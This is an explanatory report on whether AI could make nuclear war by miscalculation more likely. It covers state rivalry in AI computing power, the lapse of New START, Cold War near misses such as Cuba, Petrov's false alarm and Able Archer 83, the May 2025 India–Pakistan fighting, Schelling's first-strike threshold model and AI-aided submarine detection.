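# AI, a Divided World and the Risk of War by Miscalculation

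## What do miscalculation, polarisation and inequality between states mean?

War by miscalculation is war that begins or spreads because a government acts on a wrong estimate of a rival. It became a central worry of strategists during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other and had to guess, sometimes within minutes, what the other was doing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the worry a new form, because armed forces are adopting it to sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons, and governments now treat it as a source of national power that a rival might get first.

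Fighting between states has become more common. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, with at least 13 states taking part.

### Miscalculation and escalation

A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of a rival's power, intentions or likely response. A government can get one of these right and another wrong. In April 1982 Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands, assuming that Britain would not go to war for them, but Britain sent a fleet. The junta had misjudged Britain's response, which is different from an accident such as misreading a radar screen or pressing the wrong button.

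Miscalculation is therefore different from accident. Strategists distinguish three ways a conflict can escalate. One is deliberate escalation, in which a government knowingly raises the stakes. Early in the Ukraine war, for example, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime". Observers widely took this as a warning to NATO to stay out, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*.

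Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect others to see it as escalation. Many satellites, communications networks and bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of a nuclear one. In May 2025, for example, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably also have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments took steps to keep the fighting from growing.

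Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells an example from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear got into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer caught the error before interceptors with nuclear weapons took off.

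The remedies differ accordingly. Better wiring would have spared Volk airfield its scare, but it would have done nothing for the Argentine junta.

### When fear becomes a reason to attack

Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis gains by striking first. Among nuclear powers it depends mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. If both sides have forces that will survive, a first strike achieves little because retaliation will follow anyway, and both can wait for better information. But if one side's forces are vulnerable to counterforce, an attack on weapons and command systems rather than cities, its leaders have a reason to fire before they lose their weapons. The rival can work this out and so has a reason to fire even sooner, which makes a false alarm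 between them far more dangerous.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so trouble can build up long before any crisis. China's nuclear build-up may be an example. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China now keeps perhaps as many as 34 warheads with operational forces. They judge that the apparent purpose is to strengthen China's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, once it has an early-warning system in place. SIPRI reports that advocates of a larger US arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles. This can continue even if neither side wants a war. But it is a security dilemma only if the motives are defensive, and China's are uncertain.

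Pre-emptive and preventive attacks are also easy to confuse. A state attacks pre-emptively because it believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventively because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example of pre-emption, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 fit the preventive pattern, since they were aimed at a weapon Iran might build rather than one it was about to fire.

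Pre-emption and preventive war also differ in the error a government is likely to make. A government that pre-empts wrongly has usually misread a warning with hours or days to decide, while one that wages a needless preventive war has misjudged the future, perhaps over years of study. Preventive war stems from a commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself not to use future power against a rival. A rising state may sincerely promise restraint but cannot prove that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. A state's lead in AI could raise the same fear among its rivals.

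### Polarity and polarisation

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system, whether or not they form camps. Polarisation is the sorting of states into hostile camps with few ties between them. Europe in 1914 had many poles and was highly polarised, with at least five great powers, most of which belonged to one of two rival alliances. Polarisation can also change while polarity stays the same. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were still the only two superpowers, but polarisation fell as they signed arms treaties and traded more.

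Neither word fits the present system neatly. There are two great powers in AI and three large ones in nuclear weapons. NATO members have armed Ukraine, while Russia has turned to North Korea and China for support. Yet the camps are not fully united. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says the two developments that most affect global security are the fraying of America's relations with its allies and the return of war between technologically advanced states. He also says governments increasingly use trade and supply chains as weapons, so ties across the divide still exist but no longer provide much reassurance.

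### Who holds AI power

Inequality between states can mean unequal AI capability, unequal nuclear forces, or an unequal ability to see what a rival is doing. A state may be strong in one and weak in another.

Computing power is the part of AI capability that outsiders can come closest to counting, because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, places 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself) and about 18% elsewhere. The American share has been rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful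 types.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. China's own industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These counts have wide margins of error. Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

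The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models, the most advanced of their time, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's data up to August 2026. The performance gap between the two countries may be small, however. An anonymous data site, *US vs China*, cites Stanford's index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. That figure is secondhand and based on a public leaderboard, which is a poor guide to military usefulness. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, could find only one real European AI company, France's Mistral, whose best model then ranked 114th on one leaderboard.

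The United States leads China by about seven to one in hardware but, on one rough measure, only slightly in model quality. Nobody knows which matters more for war. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed for the paper, thought the military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology.

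National totals don't show who owns the computing power or who makes the chips. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a government's AI strength is largely privately owned. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Both superpowers have reason to care what happens to its factories, which are mostly in Taiwan, an island that China claims.

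### Nuclear forces after New START

The ranking in nuclear weapons is quite different. Russia barely appears in the AI figures but has the largest usable stockpile, about 4,400 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate. The American stockpile is around 3,700, the lower end of the range given for the two countries in *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, a summary of SIPRI's work in the Pakistani newspaper The News. The table compares these stockpiles with Epoch's figures for each country's share of computing power.

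| | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | Usable nuclear warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 3,700 |
| China | about 10% | about 620 |
| Russia | part of the remaining 18% | about 4,400 |
| All other states | the rest of that 18% | about 1,000 |

No treaty now limits any of these arsenals. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but President Donald Trump turned the offer down, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. By the start of December no negotiations had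 begun.

The wider regime is also in poor shape. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers agree to work towards disarmament. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without consensus on a final document.

Bringing China into nuclear arms control makes agreement harder. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear "peers". One difficulty is that two powers can agree on equal ceilings, but among three, a government that fears its two rivals might act together will want to match their combined total. The three cannot all do this. If A must have at least as many warheads as B and C together, and B at least as many as A and C together,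 then C must have none.

China is a nuclear peer of Russia and the United States only in a loose sense. It has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either of them, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would have only about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile. Whether American planners treat China as a peer may matter more than the actual balance of forces.

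On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The dialogue could produce confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that make rivals more transparent to each other. Kimball is sceptical because these three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

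### From beliefs to damage

The end of New START also reduced the information available. The treaty had required the United States and Russia to declare their deployments, and Kristensen and Korda can no longer use those declarations for their estimates. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals. As states disclose less, each depends more on what it can find out for itself, and states are unequal in this ability too. AI could widen the difference. In a thought experiment, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first deployment.

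Whether AI makes war by miscalculation more likely or more destructive depends on a chain of causes. Division into camps and unequal power affect what governments believe about each other, since a government with few contacts across the divide and little information about its rival's forces has to guess more. Those beliefs then affect whether governments put forces on alert, hold back, or attack before the other side does.

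AI may affect leaders' beliefs through decision-support systems, software that gathers, interprets or ranks information for a human who decides. Such software might help leaders find the important information in a large number of reports. It might also mislead them through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AI may also affect how much damage is done if it speeds up operations or helps weapons find targets that used to be safe. Each of these links needs its own evidence. A finding that hostile camps misread each other would not show that AI makes the misreading worse, and a model's errors in a simulated crisis would not show that AI has changed real military action.

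## How did nuclear crises come close to war by mistake?

Most of what we know about misjudgement between nuclear powers comes from a few crises that took place before armed forces had modern AI. Three Cold War episodes left enough documents and testimony to compare what each side believed with what was true, although historians still disagree about them. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a fourth case, but it is much less well documented.

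### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October. The most dangerous moments came the day before, from actions that neither leader had ordered.

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents. The US Navy was hunting them without knowing about the torpedoes, as Burr and Blanton note in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002). It used practice depth charges, about the size of grenades, to signal the submarines to surface and identify themselves. President Kennedy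 was most worried in the minutes after he heard about the depth charges, his brother Robert later recalled in a passage quoted by the blog Unredacted (2010).

On the night of 27 October the submarine B-59 ran out of battery power and surfaced among its pursuers. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. By Arkhipov's account, aircraft were passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and firing their cannon, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path. Savitsky, blinded and shocked, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be readied.

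In fact the Americans were signalling, and the aircraft were firing past the submarine. Savitsky couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw what the Americans were doing, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59's crew signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, recharged the batteries and slipped away the next day.

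This version depends on the memories of a few men, most of whom were not on the tower. Ryurik Ketov, who supplied much of it, commanded a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio intercept unit, described an order to assemble the nuclear torpedo, but the National Security Archive calls his account controversial. Savitsky died before he could give his side in public. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the night only once, in 1997, and left out his own part in it. He said that if the captain had dived on instinct, nobody below could have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. The crew would have assumed they were at war, and in war the captain had authority to use his weapons.

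On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed off course over Siberia. The fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024). Washington knew that the plane was lost, but Soviet commanders could not be sure. In a letter of 28 October, quoted by Unredacted, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether such a plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". No one fired, and the U-2 returned to Alaska.

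Washington's third error was that American intelligence never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba, which arrived on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. The United States was assembling an invasion force, and if Kennedy had sent it, American troops might have met nuclear weapons that their commanders did not know were there. No one corrected the mistake during the crisis, but it did no harm because Khrushchev's retreat made an invasion unnecessary.

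### The satellite alarm of September 1983

In the next case the misleading signal came from a machine. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring the computers that processed data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off and the screen showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

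Petrov reported a false alarm after the first warning and again after the fifth. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, an article based on work at the RAND Corporation, gives three reasons besides instinct why he doubted the warnings. He knew the system had glitches and that the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Technicians told him over the intercom that they could find no missiles with their radars or telescopes. He also could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, since a real first strike would have to destroy as much of the Soviet arsenal as possible.

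Some of this evidence was weak. Ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so an empty screen meant little in the first minutes. The small number of missiles was Petrov's best reason for doubt, but he would not have had it if the sunlight had happened to cause 500 false detections.

Petrov's job was to report an attack, and he had no power to launch anything. When he reported that the alarm was false, the duty officer passed this on without asking for an explanation, and the General Staff accepted it straight away. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles sees this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not really expect a surprise attack. The system gave them at most 25 minutes' warning, and commanders who feared such an attack would have challenged an officer who dismissed the alarm so quickly. The inference is reasonable, but nobody knows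 what the same commanders would have done if Petrov had reported that the attack was real.

Soviet officials also had little faith in such machines. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, said in 1985 that American computers had often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and he thought the Soviet government should be just as wary of its own.

### Able Archer 83

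Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, the latest in an annual series of exercises in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany on 4 November. Between 7 and 11 November the staff rehearsed NATO's response, from chemical weapons to an all-out nuclear attack. Soviet officers had reason to be suspicious, because NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe and their own war plans often used exercises as cover for an offensive.

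NATO commanders regarded Able Archer as routine, but *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists several new features. The exercise was part of a larger set of manoeuvres that included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. In messages sent before the exercise, imaginary forces moved through rising levels of alert, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

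The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch the exercise. It also stopped nearly all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of this alert. He advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response, the obvious precaution, which a Soviet commander who already feared an attack could have taken as confirmation. The exercise ended without incident.

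Perroots came to believe that war had been close. When he retired in January 1989, he sent a warning around the government. It led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House, to investigate. The board's staff reviewed American intelligence files and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In 1990 the board concluded that Washington might unwittingly have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since nobody had told him how Soviet thinking was changing.

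The intelligence agencies had been calmer, concluding in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But when Perroots pressed his case in 1989, two senior CIA officials replied that the alert was "a worrisome episode" (National Security Archive, 2025). They conceded that another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert with serious consequences.

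Miles thinks the war scare is a myth. He objects that the board studied what Westerners believed about Soviet fears, which is weak evidence of the fears themselves. Most of the story comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up in the archives.

Miles looked instead at the records of the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak military's report covered Able Archer in little more than a page. East Germany had a spy inside NATO headquarters who saw no preparations for war. A Soviet general said later that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo,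 the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters.

Miles's most telling point is that the Soviet alert ended, by his account, on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most watchful. The American account differs slightly, with the halt in flying lasting until the 10th.

Other Soviet documents do show concern about NATO's exercises. In a February 1984 analysis, also published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from preparation for "large-scale aggression". A separate collection, reposted in the History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, includes Politburo-level warnings about the risks of that autumn's exercises. Its editors conclude that senior figures feared a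 Western first strike "to varying degrees".

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that some Soviet units in Central Europe raised their readiness, and neither has produced a record of leaders in Moscow deciding to strike first. Miles has the better evidence on the political leadership, but he has less on the commanders of the air units because much of the Soviet material is still closed. Those commanders mattered because they could have started an exchange of alerts while the Politburo's attention was elsewhere.

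### A computer that was meant to give warning

The dispute over Able Archer is partly about a computer that was part of RYaN, a project the KGB and its allies began in the early 1980s to detect Western preparations for war. The name came from the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. Agents were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at the White House, big blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The computer was to weigh their reports together, faster than human analysts could.

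Jones and colleagues report that, according to the 1990 review, a related Soviet model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45% of America's by 1984. The board saw RYaN as part of a loop in which leaders' anxiety led them to demand more reports, which made them more anxious.

Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. Its designers did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986, and the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service considered RYaN a waste of time. Miles is probably right about the state of the computer. But the reporting had already started, and Gordievsky said that KGB posts abroad had to send alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Such a rule would have filled the files with false signs of war however good the computer was.

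### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how two nuclear states can misread each other while both are trying to limit the violence. *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, reconstructs the fighting. Clary wrote it within weeks of the ceasefire, after both governments and their media had put out a great deal of false information, and warns that it will certainly need revision.

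On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. It avoided Pakistani military targets and described the strikes as "non-escalatory". But two of the targets were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck so deep since the 1971 war. According to Clary's reading of the evidence, Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Both governments could have stopped there and claimed some success, but Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down the aircraft was not enough to deter another attack.

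That night a wave of drones flew at Indian cities and bases. India blamed Pakistan and attacked Pakistani air-defence radars the next morning, stressing that it was responding in the same domain and with the same intensity. This was still inadvertent escalation, though on a small scale. Pakistan publicly denied sending the drones, so to Pakistanis who believed the denial, India's response was a new act of aggression. Even those who doubted the denial may not have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, were a proportionate response to drones over much smaller Indian cities.

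By 9 May intelligence had alarmed American officials, and Vice President J.D. Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high risk of "dramatic escalation". The fighting escalated that night. Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India, but there is no evidence that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attacks or had misread signs of a coming Indian strike. Soon afterwards India hit air bases and radar sites across Pakistan, including the Nur Khan air base near the capital, and Pakistan fired drones and ballistic missiles at Indian bases.

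Nur Khan is in the same military area as the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, although the headquarters' offices are more than a kilometre away. The Stimson Center study finds no sign that India was aiming at nuclear facilities, but it does not establish whether Pakistan understood that. On the morning of 10 May, the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

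The fighting stopped that afternoon after the two countries' military operations chiefs agreed a ceasefire over an existing hotline. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had been carrying messages between the governments. Each side had surprised the other, but neither escalated by much more than it intended. Clary thinks that by the last night neither could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate. Both chose to stop, although either could have found a reason to continue.

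### Luck or caution?

One explanation of why these crises ended safely is luck. Its best-known advocate is Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the source of the story of the bear at Duluth. Sagan applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to nuclear weapons. Perrow argued that when a system has many parts that affect each other in unforeseen ways, with little slack between them, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can fail. Organisations also learn slowly from mistakes that their members have reason to hide. As Sagan would expect, the Soviet submarine commanders left out what had happened on B-59 when they drafted their report for Moscow in December 1962.

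The other explanation is caution. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because anyone can work out what a nuclear war would do. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his view that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". The crises themselves provide evidence for this. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told an American visitor that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger the two countries' common enemy. Miles argues that such shared understanding did much to prevent a war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, similarly argues that past crises in South Asia ended partly because a shared fear of nuclear war led each side to trust the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange.

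Waltz's argument works best for leaders who have time to think and know that war has not yet started. It works less well for Savitsky, because fear of starting a nuclear war cannot restrain a man who believes that one has already begun. The luck argument, in turn, can make a crisis look closer to war than it was. Petrov's alarm had to pass through the General Staff and the political leadership before anyone could launch a missile, and any of them might have doubted it.

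Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the accounts focus on different people. Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious, and so in the end were the governments of India and Pakistan, but the outcome on the Soviet submarine B-59 depended partly on who happened to be on a stairway.

Counting the near misses would not settle the matter, partly because the list is incomplete. The B-59 incident stayed secret for more than thirty years, and Zatsepina points out that other cases may still be classified. Governments can also remove information they have already made public. In 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's warning, from its official history of American foreign policy.

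Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the most important number, the chance that each would have ended in war. Suppose that historians agreed on 20 near misses. If each had carried a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all 20 would have been 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. With a risk of one in a hundred it would have been 82%, and with one in a thousand, 98%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against the one-in-ten figure, but it is little help in telling whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the incidents were equally risky and independent of one another, which they were not, since Washington and Moscow made changes between them, such as setting up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

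Each incident can also support either argument. The Petrov incident, for example, can be read as proof that a machine nearly started a war or that the human check worked. Miles observes that with so few cases, a new interpretation of one can change the overall picture.

### Why some people could wait

Savitsky had perhaps a couple of minutes to decide what was happening, and the Soviet leadership would have had less than half an hour if Petrov had reported an attack. India and Pakistan had hours between their exchanges, which was enough time for telephone calls. More time lets people look for a second source of information, though it does not by itself remove a misunderstanding.

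The signals in these crises were ambiguous. A practice depth charge still explodes, and an exercise in authorising the use of nuclear weapons is meant to resemble the real thing. People tend to interpret such signals according to what they already expect of the enemy. This happened on 1 September 1983, when a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board strayed into Soviet airspace and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing everyone aboard. Later that month, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told an East German colleague that Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a spying mission. As for the idea that it might be a passenger plane, he said, "Everything pointed in the other direction".

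Circumstances, as well as calm, helped these men to wait. Arkhipov had the standing to call a captain back, and he could see the American ships from the tower. Petrov could ask the radar technicians, and his superiors were willing to take his word. Perroots was free to leave American forces as they were. On 24 November 1983 the Politburo made it easier for Soviet air defences to wait as well, by deciding that they would not shoot down another foreign aircraft if it strayed into Soviet airspace.

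## Could AI make striking first look safer than waiting?

A government that receives an ambiguous warning has to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of attacking. In the Cold War crises, time and a second source of information helped people to wait. A government has less reason to wait if it expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack. AI could make waiting look riskier by making nuclear forces easier to find, cut off or intercept.

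### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with the research institute RAND, asked whether two rational governments could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) introduces the same argument with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Similarly, when surprise brings an advantage, a state may attack because it fears that its rival is frightened enough to attack first.

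A simple version needs three numbers. A state loses F if it strikes first, mostly because some of the rival's weapons survive and hit back. It loses S if the rival strikes first. It believes with probability p that the rival will strike. Striking costs F. Waiting costs S with probability p and otherwise nothing, which is pS on average. So striking looks better when pS is greater than F, or in other words when

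p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 60, the threshold is 60%. A government that sees a 30% chance of attack will wait, because the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 60 from striking. Now suppose that new technology lets the state destroy more of the rival's weapons in a first strike, so that F falls to 20 and the threshold to 20%. The expected loss from waiting is still 30, but the loss from striking is now only 20, so the same 30% chance of attack gives the government a reason to strike first.

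Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, published a more general form of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". The simple version assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Ellsberg's version allows for a loss, C, even without an attack. A government that is losing a conventional war or facing an uprising at home might face such a loss. The threshold then becomes (F − C)/(S − C). With F at 20 and C at 10, it drops from 20% to about 11%.

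The simple version also assumes that striking first prevents the rival's strike. Suppose instead that when the rival really is about to attack, the state gets in first only half the time and otherwise suffers the full S. With F at 20, the threshold then rises to 33%, so a 30% fear of attack is again too low to make striking look safer. Leaders may also count the horror of starting a nuclear war as part of F, which would raise the threshold further.

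If country A builds sensors that can find country B's missiles, A's threshold F falls, because fewer of B's weapons would survive to hit back. B's F may not change, since A's weapons are as safe as before, but B's p rises because B can see that A now has less reason to wait.

### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling expected to find that fears multiply as each side worries about the other's worries, but for governments that calculate, he found a threshold instead. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side a basic chance of attacking when it should not, through accident, madness or error, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. At 20% each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. But if one side's chance is 80%, the other does better by attacking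 first, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too. With these values, the danger stays at its basic level until either side's chance passes 50%, when war becomes certain.

The same thing happens in the simpler model. Say that sensors have made A stronger and lowered its threshold to 20%, and that A sees a 25% chance of B attacking for reasons of its own. A will strike. B can work this out, so B's p goes to 100% and B tries to strike first, even though its own threshold is still 60%.

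Fear can also grow gradually. Schelling thought this would happen if people shot from nervousness, or if governments relied on imperfect warning systems. Setting a warning system to react to less evidence makes it less likely to miss an attacking plane but more likely to mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more afraid will sensibly make this change. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to make the same change.

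Suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 5% plus half the chance it sees on the other side. Both chances then settle at 10%. If each side reacts more strongly, adding four-fifths instead of half, they settle at 25%. That danger would lead a government with a threshold of 20% to strike first, but not one with a threshold of 60%. So technology that lowers F and technology that speeds up reactions are more dangerous together than either is alone.

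Schelling's calm result for calculating governments depends on both sides knowing the basic chances. Real governments have to guess them.

### Looking for submarines

A second strike can fail in three ways, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained on an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The attacker can destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles after launch. Any of these would lower F. To destroy the weapons, the attacker has to find the submarines, which most experts consider the safest place to keep them.

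AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. These include sonar, the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake that a submerged submarine can leave on the surface, which satellite radar can sometimes detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. Pimpale thinks these could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Satellites would give only occasional glimpses, and Pimpale concedes that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously.

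Submarines are hard to track underwater. Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar can scan the surface but not what is below it. Low-frequency sound travels far but arrives distorted, and commercial shipping is adding background noise while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines have sometimes collided underwater because neither crew detected the other. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but he thinks that even there, deploying enough sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

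The hunted navy can also fight back by jamming sensors, sabotaging those in its own waters, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who worked through many of these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines could sail from two open coasts and never had this problem. How well submarines can hide may therefore differ between navies, and a general verdict on whether the oceans are transparent is of little use to a navy with a few noisy boats. Stefanick's forecast would also be less secure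 if AI greatly sped up research on sensing and one side gained a lead before the other could adapt.

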